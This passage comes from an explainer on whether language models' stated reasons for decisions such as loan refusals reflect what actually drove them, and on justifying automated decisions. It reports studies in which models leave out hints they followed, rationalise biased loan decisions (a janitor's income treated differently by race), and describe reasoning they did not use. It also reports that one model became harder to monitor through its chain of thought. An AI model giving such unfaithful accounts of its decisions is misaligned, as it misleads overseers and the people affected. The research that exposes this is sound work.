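Rudin's proposals suit data that fits in a table, such as incomes and debts. A bank that uses a language model to read an applicant's whole file can't easily replace the model with three rules, but it can ask the model for reasons. The model might write that the applicant's debts are high and that two missed payments suggest trouble ahead, and then write "refuse". Most applicants would find this explanation easier to follow than a set of Shapley values, and it can include facts that the application form doesn't ask for, such as a stay in hospital.

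A language model generates its stated reasons the same way it generates any other text. If it refuses someone a loan, it can give sensible grounds whether or not they influenced the refusal, because such grounds are common in the text it learned from. Invented reasons may still justify the decision, but they don't explain how the model reached it.

### What faithful reasoning would require

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, propose four conditions for a chain of thought to be faithful:

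- **Causal relevance.** Each step has to make a difference. If someone could change "the debts are high" to "the debts are low" and the model would still refuse, that step was irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence.** The conclusion has to come from the written reasoning. In one example, a model adds up the sides of a triangle, 5, 12 and 13 cm, and gets 30. Someone then puts the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" in the prompt, and the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the line.
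- **Completeness.** The reasoning has to disclose every factor that was critical to the result, though not every internal calculation.
- **Soundness.** The steps should follow proper standards, such as logic or the law.

Soundness is the least strict of the four conditions. Barez and colleagues say it isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly, but they later call all four jointly necessary. For loans, it seems right not to require soundness. "The applicant's surname sounds foreign, so refuse" is a terrible reason, but it could be a faithful account of how the model reached its decision.

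Many researchers rely on a model's written reasoning without checking whether it gives the model's real reasons. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and 21.7% based methods or safety claims on the assumption that the reasoning reflects the model's computation. The share was 14 of 35 among medical papers and 3 of 13 among law and finance papers.

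### Planting a hint

Nobody has a list of a model's real reasons to compare with its written ones. Researchers get around this by planting one cause themselves. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Pick another option at random, say D, and ask again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D."
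3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to D, since the hint then very probably made the difference.
4. Check whether the new reasoning mentions the hint. If it does, the reasoning counts as faithful, and otherwise as unfaithful.

A second language model usually does the checking. When Zaman and Srivastava ran the test on three small models, at least 80% of the reasoning counted as unfaithful for every combination of model, dataset and type of hint. A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, the starting point for many later papers, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

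Those low figures don't hold for every model. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering, on 498 questions with six types of hint. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, and training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. The measurement is rough, however. Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

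Which text people read also matters. A reasoning model writes a long "thinking" passage and then a shorter answer, and a bank would presumably base its letter on the answer. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint, and searched the thinking and the answer for words related to that hint. The words appeared only in the thinking in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. A word search misses paraphrases and can count unrelated uses of words like "source" or "pattern", but these errors would not easily explain the gap between 55.4% and 0.5%.

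### Changing one fact about an applicant

A more realistic test changes one fact about a person and compares the model's decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran this test on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Qwen. The models decided whether to interview job candidates (1,336 résumés paired with job descriptions), approve loans (2,500 synthetic applications) and admit students (1,500 synthetic applications). The loan and admission prompts included an instruction to think step by step before deciding.

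Arcuschin and colleagues were looking for what they call unverbalized biases. By "bias" they mean any systematic shift in decisions, fair or unfair. Take a concept $c$, such as religious affiliation, and an application $x$. The test needs two versions of the application, $x_c^+$, which promotes the concept, and $x_c^-$, which removes it or replaces it with its opposite. Let $M$ be 1 if the model approves and 0 if it rejects. The pairs with different decisions fall into two groups:

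$$D^+=\{x: M(x_c^+)=1,\ M(x_c^-)=0\},\qquad D^-=\{x: M(x_c^+)=0,\ M(x_c^-)=1\}$$

The concept is an unverbalized bias if two conditions hold. First, the sizes of $D^+$ and $D^-$ differ by more than chance would explain, according to McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results. Second, the model's reasoning cites the concept as a reason for the decision in no more than 30% of the pairs in the two groups.

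Suppose a researcher writes two versions of each of 1,000 loan applications, differing only in the applicant's religion. The model makes the same decision on both versions of 900. Of the other 100, it approves 70 only when the applicant belongs to a minority religion and 30 only when the applicant belongs to the majority one, so the approval rate is 4 percentage points higher for the minority versions. If religion made no difference, the 100 should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. If the model's reasoning cites religion in only 12 of the 100 pairs, the model has an unverbalized bias.

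The comparison of the two groups is necessary because each version ran only once, so some pairs would get different decisions by chance alone.

Language models set up most of the test. One read 30 sample applications for each task, without seeing any decisions, and proposed concepts that might affect them. Another wrote the paired versions, and a third removed 42% of the candidate concepts because their versions also differed in other ways. Testing many concepts makes false alarms likely, so Arcuschin and colleagues divided the usual significance threshold by the number tested. They also tried the method on a model that they had instructed to apply a known bias. The method flagged 34 of the 40 biases they told the model to conceal and none of the 40 they told it to state openly.

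The best-known result comes from a test of Claude Sonnet 4 on loan applications. In the published example, two applications had the same financial details and differed in one sentence about religious affiliation. The model rejected one and treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in its reasoning. It approved the other and wrote that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It did not give religion as a factor in either case. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 93 extra approvals. It cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

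Arcuschin and colleagues found similar shifts for other models and other facts:

| Task and model | Version with more approvals | Difference in approval rate | Flipped cases that cited it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loan, Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 points | 12.4% |
| Loan, Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 points | 1.7% |
| Loan, Gemma 3 27B | Formal language | 4.4 points | 2.4% |
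| Loan, Gemma 3 12B | Flawless English | 3.5 points | 1.0% |
| Hiring, QwQ-32B | Fluent Spanish | 4.0 points | 11.8% |
| Admission, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Female applicant | 4.3 points | 10.9% |

In one of the ethnicity pairs, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model wrote in its reasoning that this was exceptionally high for a janitor and might indicate fraud, and it rejected him. When the application described him as African American, the model called the same figure a "strong income level" and approved the loan. A loan officer who read only one of these texts would have no reason to be suspicious, since it is reasonable to doubt a janitor's six-figure income.

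There were 52 such findings, with an average shift of 3.4 points. Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. About a third of the 52 have a 95% confidence interval that includes zero, probably because the intervals, unlike McNemar's test, don't account for the pairing. Some versions may also have differed in ways that the filter did not catch. A factor that the reasoning leaves out isn't necessarily improper, since a second language may be useful in a job even if the employer didn't ask for one in the advertisement.

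These results describe many of a model's decisions taken together, so they are weaker evidence about any single decision. Each version ran only once, so any one flipped pair, including the janitor's, could be due to the model's random choice of words. To find out whether religion made the difference for one refused applicant, the bank would have to run both versions of that applicant's file many times and compare the refusal rates.

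The test is also lenient, because it counts a concept as cited even when the reasoning mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote about applicants' demographics, and in loan cases it called them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". A model that wrote this but still approved one group more often because of its demographics would give a false account of its decisions, and the test wouldn't flag it. Grok had few unverbalized biases, and Arcuschin and colleagues call it the most transparent of the seven models, but that description may be too generous.

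### Looking inside the model

Researchers can sometimes check a model's explanation against its computation. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, using attribution graphs, which map how features inside a network contribute to one another and to the output. The model combined features that did addition with others that worked like entries in a lookup table, including one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, its reply described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. That method does give 95, but the description left out the lookup entries.

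The model gave this account after it had answered, so the case is most relevant to a bank that gets a decision first and asks for the reasons later. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' cases, the model reasoned before it answered. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that reached 4, but the internal analysis showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 to produce that answer.

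Barez and colleagues think a language model's stated reasons can differ from its real ones partly because of how the model is built. The network works on many things in parallel, but a written argument can follow only one line at a time. The network may also have several routes to the same answer. In one example, someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from the reasoning about the square root of 144, and the model still answers 12. They acknowledge that most of the evidence for this comes from smaller models.

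Attribution graphs take a lot of work and don't scale well to large models. Newer tools translate a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, into plain words. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether three of these tools help to explain ordinary behaviour. An AI agent first found odd responses and looked for their causes by editing the prompt. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B misstated, in 26 of 30 attempts, which numbers a short piece of code could produce. The code named its two inputs "max" and "min", although it didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

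Karvonen and colleagues then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it had only the text of the exchange, and in others it could also use one of the tools. None of the tools improved its predictions or those of models from OpenAI and Google. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they rarely connected the two. For edits that changed the behaviour, the causal link appeared explicitly in one tool's output in only 0.6% of cases.

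The same kinds of tools did well in earlier studies, where researchers had trained a hidden quirk into a model and the tools found ideas that weren't in the prompt. A refused loan is more like the cases in the newer study, because the cause of the refusal is probably in the applicant's file. For now, editing the file and rerunning the model seems a better way to check the model's stated reasons than inspecting its activations. It's also cheap, at roughly $1 to $2 for a full investigation of one behaviour.

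### When written reasoning is more informative

Zaman and Srivastava think hint tests make written reasoning look worse than it is. They argue that a short text can't include everything that happened in the network, so leaving out the hint may only show that the reasoning is incomplete. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test, replaced all of it with three dots, and checked whether the answer changed. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. In those cases the reasoning had affected the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

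They also generated 128 responses to each question instead of one. If $n$ of them follow the hint and $c$ of those mention it, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen responses mentions it is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 16 responses, this chance rose to nearly 90% for one model when the hint came from a professor, but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra responses made little difference when the hint was in the prompt's metadata or consisted of black squares marking an option.

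A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its responses to each question would mention it at least once in 16 tries about 89% of the time, so a figure of 90% offers little reassurance to a refused applicant, who gets only one letter. Under Barez and colleagues' conditions, reasoning that omits the factor that changed the answer is incomplete and therefore unfaithful. But Zaman and Srivastava are surely right that an incomplete account can still be partly true, and the hint test treats it the same as one that is entirely false.

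Another defence of written reasoning is that hard problems require it. A model that can't solve a problem in one go has to write down intermediate results and use them, so the text is part of the computation. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this on mathematics problems. They cut the reasoning off after each step, had the model finish it 50 times, and recorded the share of completions that reached its original answer. They counted a step as consequential if it clearly changed that share by more than 10 percentage points. Almost every response to the hardest competition problems had at least one consequential step. Fewer responses did on easier problems, including school-level word problems, which suggests that the model often didn't need the reasoning to reach its answer.

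Even on hard problems, it's difficult to tell from the text which steps mattered. In one response, the model checked its own work twice in almost identical words. The first check had no effect, but in the second the model found a sign error, which raised its chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. When Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the steps that mattered, the models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible.

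It isn't clear where loan decisions fall on this scale. If the file contains a few figures and the policy is short, the model can probably reach a verdict without writing anything, and its reasoning may have little effect on that verdict. The model may need the reasoning when a policy requires several calculations. A bank could find out by using Du and colleagues' method of cutting off the reasoning at various points and checking when the verdict is settled. But even reasoning that the model needs can be incomplete. A model may have to write out its calculation of the ratio of debt to income, and still judge the result differently depending on the applicant's religion without mentioning it.

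### Newer models, and training for faithfulness

Most of these results come from models released in 2025. The leading models of late 2026 are harder for outsiders to test, because many show users only a summary of their reasoning. There are also signs that the reasoning itself has become less informative. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI's own evaluations found a "substantial decrease" in how well GPT-6 Astra can be monitored through its chain of thought. OpenAI says its evidence so far comes largely from tests that instruct the model to evade monitoring, an instruction no bank would give.

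Training can make written reasoning more faithful, at least for influences that researchers choose in advance. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model for reasoning that let a second model predict how the first model would answer a changed version of the question. For example, if the original question includes a professor's opinion and the changed version omits it, good reasoning makes clear whether the answer would change. The model also fails if it says it followed the professor when the opinion made no difference. When the reasoning failed, the model rewrote it, and Hase and Potts trained the model on the improved text.

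They scored the results with the geometric mean of two rates, the share of influenced answers and the share of uninfluenced answers that the second model classified correctly. The score rose by 35 points for planted hints. For more general changes, such as asking the same question about a different substance, prediction accuracy rose by only 2 points. The training also didn't carry over to hints that argue against an answer instead of for one. This matters for lending, where nobody knows beforehand which facts in a file will sway the model.

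More faithful reasoning doesn't make the decisions better, and Hase and Potts note that a model trained this way may defer to professors as much as before. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish training a model's descriptions to match its behaviour from training its behaviour to match its descriptions. In the religion case, the first would produce a model whose explanations mention religion as a factor, and the second would produce a model whose decisions no longer depend on it. An applicant would presumably prefer the second, but a bank needs something like the first to discover that religion is affecting its decisions.

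Karvonen and colleagues trained models on a wider range of cases. They showed a model one of its own responses and asked whether a specific edit to the prompt would have changed it, using the measured result as the correct answer. The trained models got much better at this, including on types of prompt that the training hadn't covered, and came close to Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same text. They also trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words. These explanations helped weaker models predict what the trained model would do, but misled stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

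Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model has any special access to its own reasons. They trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on records of their own behaviour and of each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. Both models are small, and earlier studies of this question disagree. But if the result holds for larger models, a bank that asks its model why it refused someone gets no better evidence than it would by asking a different model trained on the same records.

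## The difference between explaining a decision and justifying it

Even a perfectly faithful explanation only shows a refused applicant which facts led to the refusal. It doesn't establish whether those facts were good grounds for refusing anyone, which can remain an open question even when the decision is fully transparent.

### A simple rule that produced false debts

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to find welfare recipients it had overpaid. A person's entitlement depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually gave only a total for the year. If that total didn't fit the earnings the person had reported, and the person didn't supply payslips or other evidence, the software divided the yearly total by 26, the number of fortnights in a year, and treated the result as the person's income in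 every fortnight.

Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year, then lost the job and earned nothing in the second half. The software would calculate

$$\frac{26{,}000}{26}=1{,}000 \text{ dollars per fortnight}$$

The person in fact earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then nothing for 13. They claimed benefits only in the second half and truthfully reported no income. Suppose, for simplicity, that the full benefit was 500 dollars a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar of income above 100. The person was entitled to the full 500. With an income of 1,000 dollars, they would have been entitled to only 50, so the software would record an overpayment of 450 dollars a fortnight, or 5,850 over the half-year, none of which the person owes.

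Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't. The government raised more than 1.7 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against over 400,000 people, and a royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

Yet the rule was easy to explain. The government could have told the person in the example how it calculated the 5,850 dollars, and anyone could have checked the arithmetic. It could have added the counterfactual explanation that there would have been no debt if the person had earned 2,600 dollars or less over the year. Both statements would have accurately described how the software worked, but neither gives any reason to think that the person had received too much.

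### What led to a decision and what counts in its favour

Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which lead someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of John, who fears he has caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows the donation service will test it and tell him the result. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since his doctor could have run the same test without putting other patients at risk.

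Software has no motives, so the counterpart of a motivating reason is whatever produced the output. In the Robodebt example, this was the averaged income. An overpayment of 5,850 dollars would have been a normative reason for demanding the money, but the person had not been overpaid that amount.

Babic and colleagues compare judging an automated decision to hearing an appeal. A trial judge who used to be a prosecutor may be inclined to believe the police. An appeal judge in an American federal court doesn't usually investigate that inclination, and asks only whether the reasons in the written judgment are sound. Similarly, a patient whom software has placed low on the waiting list for a kidney needs to hear about medical need, the chance of a successful transplant and the claims of other patients. A set of LIME coefficients wouldn't give the patient those reasons. Babic and colleagues conclude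 that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

### The case for putting justification first

Some philosophers go further and argue that justifications make transparency unnecessary. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. A decision is correct when it meets the standards that apply to decisions of its kind. For a medical treatment, these include whether it fits the patient's interests and values.
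2. Software seldom works from the facts that make a decision correct. It uses proxies that tend to accompany them, as when a hospital program uses expected spending on a patient in place of medical need.
3. A true account of how software reached an output therefore names proxies, and someone who knows only the proxies can't tell whether the decision is correct.
4. People want transparency so that they can decide whether to follow advice, check that a procedure is fair, plan ahead, challenge decisions and know whom to trust. What they need for each purpose is the reasons that make a decision right or wrong.
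5. A system that supplies those reasons serves every one of these purposes at least as well as a transparent system, so transparency has nothing left to add.

To illustrate this, they imagine a system called Justifiable AI. An opaque model makes a recommendation, and a second model, trained on the relevant subject and on moral philosophy, argues that the recommendation is correct. The argument doesn't have to match how the first model reached its recommendation. A bank gets something similar when it asks a language model to defend a refusal afterwards, except that nobody presents Justifiable AI's argument as an explanation.

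In their main example, a patient called Dave has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, but would probably cause nausea, mouth ulcers and loss of appetite. Dave comes from a culture in which shared meals are central, and he sees little point in living if he can't enjoy food. His doctor, Susan, leans towards chemotherapy. The software recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnicity, which correlates with several of the things that make it right for him.

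Dave would learn from an explanation that his ethnicity counted in the decision, and he might reject good advice because of that. With a justification, he would learn that the treatment would take away something he lives for. The justification would also help Susan, who recorded his background in her notes but overlooked what it meant. Even if she knows the software is usually right, she can't tell whether she or the software has made the mistake this time, and she hasn't found the gap by rechecking her own reasoning.

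The example is persuasive partly because the recommendation is assumed to be right. Software that infers a love of food from ethnicity will be wrong about some patients. Having the stated reason helps Dave because he can check it against his own wishes. But learning that the software inferred it from his ethnicity would give him and Susan a good reason to check carefully.

The fourth and fifth steps are also less secure for some purposes than for others. The argument about planning is that an applicant can't change his race if he learns that it counted against him, but he can try to earn a steady income and keep a good credit score. This helps only if someone at the bank reads the reasons and decides by them. The philosophers accept this limit, since they are discussing recommendations that a person may reject. If the software in effect decides alone, the applicant has to satisfy the model's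 actual rule, and reasonable standards may be a poor guide to it.

On challenging decisions, they hold that how software reached an output has no bearing on whether the output meets the right standards. This is strictly true of Robodebt, where the debt was false because of what the person had earned, and the same figure would have been just as false however it was calculated. However, someone who receives a demand about income from several years ago may not know what is wrong with it. If they learned that the software had spread their annual income evenly across the year, they would know to look for payslips and would have reason to think that many other people had the same problem.

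### Reliable answers, bogus reasons and hidden discrimination

One objection is that a good track record is enough to justify a decision. Babic and colleagues point out that people take paracetamol although scientists don't fully understand how it relieves pain. Suppose system A is right 99% of the time but its answers come without reasons, while system B is right 80% of the time and its answers each come with an argument. When they disagree, it seems wiser to follow A.

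The reply is that B's argument may reveal that this is one of the cases A gets wrong, for instance by pointing to conclusive evidence against A's answer. That is correct in principle, but an argument would have to be very good to outweigh the difference in reliability. If each question has two possible answers and the systems make errors independently, only A is right in 0.99 × 0.20 = 19.8% of cases, and only B is right in 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.8%. A is therefore right in about 96% of disagreements. Now suppose a doctor finds B's arguments convincing in 90% of the disagreements where B is right and 30% of those where it is wrong. After reading a convincing one, she should put the probability that A is right at

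$$\frac{0.198\times 0.3}{0.198\times 0.3+0.008\times 0.9}\approx 0.89$$

So she should usually still follow A. Reasons would matter more if the two systems were closer in reliability, or if she could check the decisive fact herself. Defenders of justifiability add that a system can be both reliable and justifiable, so nobody has to choose between the two.

A second objection is that Justifiable AI writes an argument for every recommendation, including the wrong ones, and people may accept a bad decision because the argument for it reads well. Defenders reply that a sound argument has force even if people sometimes mistake a bad argument for a sound one. They add that developers can make the first model more reliable, so that the second has fewer mistakes to defend. They also argue that people find it easier to spot a flaw in someone else's argument than to construct a sound one, which is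 why academic journals use peer review. Finally, they say that an argument for a wrong decision must contain a false claim or a faulty step, which an expert could find.

Experiments can show how often people find such flaws, but the last reply seems too optimistic even in theory. In the tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, neither the text rejecting the janitor's loan nor the text approving it contained an obvious mistake. Where standards leave room for judgment, a fluent writer can defend either decision. Babic and colleagues also prefer justification to explanation, but they doubt that software should write the justifications, because facts in a dataset can't determine which ethical principle should come first.

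Good reasons supplied afterwards can also hide discrimination. In another imagined case, a bank refuses Sam, a Black applicant with a credit score of 680, and the reason generated by the second model is that his score is below 720. A bank could reasonably set that standard. But this bank typically refuses similar white applicants only if they score below 660, which would also be a reasonable standard. A banker who reviews one case at a time would not notice that the standards differ.

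The defenders reply that transparency wouldn't settle the matter either. Past injustice has left some groups with less wealth and lower incomes, so an accurate model of default will probably use race or something correlated with it, such as an address. Finding race in the formula therefore doesn't prove that the procedure is unfair. An auditor who compared the bank's stated reasons across many decisions would discover that it applies two standards. We already judge human officials by whether their stated reasons are sensible and consistent, without trying to read their minds.

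Comparing many decisions is surely the right way to catch what happened to Sam, but it can miss a discriminatory rule that is applied consistently. Tajouri and colleagues describe a company whose software rejects every job applicant from outside an affluent neighbourhood. The company says it hires nearby residents to help the local economy. Every rejection fits this reason, so a check for consistency would find no problem, even if the company chose the rule to exclude poorer or ethnic-minority applicants.

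Evidence of that motive would change most people's view of the rejections. Babic and colleagues make a similar exception in their comparison with the courts, where an appeal judge who normally ignores motives would care if the trial judge had taken a bribe. Still, they think that requiring a justification checks power even when the justification is false, because it commits the institution to a claim that others can examine. Someone could ask the company, for example, why a poorer district just as close to the office doesn't count as local.

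### Who owes a justification to whom

Tajouri and colleagues think a justification should give the affected person reasons they can find reasonable, even if the decision is unwelcome. In their loan example, "your income is below the threshold" only explains the refusal. The lender begins to justify it by saying that the threshold balances wider access to credit against the risk of lending people more than they can repay.

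They find that such justifications often fail in French university admissions. The education ministry can say that its national platform, Parcoursup, complies with the law and uses a better algorithm than the one it replaced. Rejected applicants with good marks often don't dispute either point, but they believe that good students deserve a place on the course they choose, and the ministry's reasons don't address that belief. Around 23,000 applicants a year appeal to the regional education authorities. Others write to the universities, where a single department can receive 500 to 1,000 requests and often sends standard replies.

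However, the recipient's acceptance is an uncertain test. The hiring company's story might satisfy some of the people the company excludes, and Tajouri and colleagues acknowledge that an institution can give acceptable reasons instead of its true ones. A disappointed family may also reject a good account of why a course had too few places.

Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation &lt; Justification*, argue that institutions should justify themselves mainly to regulators with the power to penalise them. They imagine a driver who is paralysed in a crash and asks why it happened. A report describes the forces on the wheel and the molecular structure of the car's plastic. The report may be accurate, but the driver wants to know why a wheel came off a car that the manufacturer had serviced a month earlier. Gillis and Simons think technical explanations of models often leave people's real questions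 unanswered in the same way. Facebook could let users see how their News Feed would change if they were of another sex or lived in another state, but users still wouldn't learn why Facebook ranks posts by engagement. Offering this feature might even help the company, because users would feel that it had answered for its choices.

Gillis and Simons want regulators to ask an institution what its goals are, why it chose its target, training data and features, and how its staff and software interact. They prefer regulators because most people struggle even with simple disclosures, and because discrimination is often visible only across many decisions. These questions would have exposed Robodebt's flaw, since there was no good reason to treat a yearly average as the income for a particular fortnight. But having a body that can ask them isn't enough. Australia's ombudsman investigated the scheme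 in 2017, and the government kept averaging incomes for more than two years afterwards.

These two positions are compatible. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) want institutions to justify both the individual outcome and the system as a whole to the people affected, so that they can decide whether and where to object. But they leave it to public institutions to judge whether a system is legitimate. As an example, they drafted an information sheet about a system that Austria's employment agency had planned to use to rate jobseekers. The sheet gives arguments for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm someone.

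### Justifying the whole system

For Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, a single decision gets its justification from the system that produced it. They would have the institution make four things public:

- the system's goals and moral constraints, and why they are worth pursuing;
- how the designers translated those goals into quantities that a computer can work with;
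- how well the system performs by those measures, and on what test data;
- proof that the institution applies the same system to everyone.

If the goals, the translation and the performance are all justified, and the institution applies the system consistently, every decision is justified, even those based on wrong predictions. Loi and colleagues adapt this idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that people's shares of wealth are just if they result from just institutions that are applied impartially. On this view, a bank that refuses everyone with an estimated default risk above 20% may be justified in refusing an applicant at 24% who would have repaid.

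Robodebt fails this test at the translation step. Recovering overpayments is a legitimate goal, but a yearly average doesn't measure what someone earned in a given fortnight, so applying the rule consistently only gave more people false debts.

Loi and colleagues expect the public to judge systems from an impartial standpoint. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, is more interested in political disagreement, and wants officials to defend the systems they use to citizens who may have different values. Pamuk lists five things that might need justifying: the decision about one person, the rule behind it, the choice of what to optimise, the training of the model, and the effects on society. Counterfactuals and technical transparency mostly address the first two. Pamuk thinks officials should concentrate on the other three, because that is where they make choices about who gains and who loses.

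Britain's school grades in 2020 show the difference. After cancelling exams because of the pandemic, the government used an algorithm to assign grades from each school's past results and its teachers' rankings of their pupils. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. One of them might have been given the counterfactual explanation that a higher ranking would have meant a better grade, which was true but wouldn't have revealed the wider pattern. According to Pamuk, the government's own account was more useful. The government had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results close to past averages, and people could connect those aims to the students who lost out. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned, although Pamuk notes that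 the algorithm hadn't broken any law.

Publishing information doesn't guarantee this kind of debate. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania released much of the data and method behind a tool that scores children's risk of mistreatment. Researchers studied the tool and disagreed about whether it was biased. Pamuk argues that county officials never publicly defended their trade-offs to the families most affected.

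A decision can be wrong even if the system as a whole is defensible. The bank may have an excellent lending policy but a false record of this applicant's missed payments, or the policy may ignore something important. Loi and colleagues consider a person who accepts the system but asks for an exception. They answer that an arbitrary exception is incompatible with equal respect, as when a hospital that allocates scarce treatment by lottery gives it to the head physician's son. Making an exception for everyone who wants one would defeat the system's purpose. But an applicant who missed payments while in hospital has a better case, because the bank could make the same exception for everyone in that position. If payments missed during illness are a poor sign of default, the exception would also improve the bank's predictions.

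## What it means for a single decision to be correct

According to Loi and colleagues, a bank with a defensible lending policy may be justified in refusing someone at 24% who would have repaid. Many people would still say the bank made the wrong decision about that applicant. Both views can be right, because a decision can be correct in one sense and incorrect in another.

### The fact, the evidence and the actual decision

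Freiesleben, Meding and König define two of these senses in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* They start from a fact that matters to the decision maker but that nobody can observe at the time, such as whether an applicant would default. Let $y$ be 1 if the applicant would default and 0 if not, and let a decision $d$ be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. A decision is correct in outcome if it matches the fact:

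$$d^*=y$$

They call this "normatively correct". The norm is only the decision maker's rule, which here is that loans should go to people who will repay them.

The bank can't apply that rule directly, so it relies on recorded features $x$, such as income and missed payments. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability of default for people with those features, and $\tau$ the threshold. A decision is correct on the evidence, or "epistemically correct", if it follows from that probability:

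$$d(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p(x)>\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The bank doesn't know $p(x)$ either. It has a model's estimate, $\hat p$, and a record, $\tilde x$, that may contain mistakes. So the decision it actually makes is

$$\hat d(\tilde x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat p(\tilde x)>\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A decision that is correct on the evidence can still be wrong in outcome because of chance or something the features leave out. A borrower with a high salary and little debt may have an accident and stop paying. A decision can also fail to be correct on the evidence, either because the model's estimate is off or because the record is wrong. The record might, for example, include a court judgment against someone with the same name.

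Suppose the bank estimates that four applicants, A, B, C and D, each have a 24% probability of default, and refuses them all. The model is accurate, but the bank has attached other people's missed payments to the files of C and D. With correct records, the estimate for each of them would be 12%.

| Applicant | True probability of default | What the applicant would have done | Correct on the evidence? | Correct in outcome? |
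| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 24% | Repaid | Yes | No |
| B | 24% | Defaulted | Yes | Yes |
| C | 12% | Repaid | No | No |
| D | 12% | Defaulted | No | Yes |

The bank was lucky with D. An inaccurate estimate affects the decision only if it falls on the wrong side of the threshold. If an applicant's true probability is 40% and the model estimates 24%, the refusal is still correct on the evidence.

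### Where the 20% threshold comes from

Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit, a default costs it 4, and a refusal earns nothing. If the probability of default is $p$, the bank can expect a loan to earn

$$(1-p)\times 1-p\times 4=1-5p$$

This is positive only if $p$ is below 20%. In general, if a repaid loan earns $g$ and a default costs $l$, the threshold is $g/(g+l)$.

At a 24% chance of default, the bank expects to lose 0.2 per loan. If it made 100 such loans, 76 borrowers would repay and earn it 76, and 24 would default and cost it 96, so it would lose 20. Refusing all 100 is therefore correct on the evidence, even though 76 of the refusals are wrong in outcome because those borrowers would have repaid. The bank can't avoid these errors with the same data, because it can't tell which borrowers would repay.

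A bank's decision to refuse a loan can be correct on the evidence even if the applicant would probably have repaid it. A bank that wanted to make as few mistakes as possible, whatever they cost, would refuse only applicants with more than a 50% chance of defaulting.

Legal theorists derive standards of proof in the same way. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives, a court should convict if

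$$\frac{\Pr(\text{guilty})}{1-\Pr(\text{guilty})}>\frac{\text{cost of convicting an innocent person}}{\text{cost of acquitting a guilty one}}$$

If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the probability of guilt has to exceed 90% for a conviction to be correct. In a civil case where both mistakes are equally bad, the probability that the defendant is liable has to exceed 50%. Lending to a bad borrower costs the bank four times as much as refusing a good one, so refusing is correct when the probability that the borrower is bad exceeds 20%.

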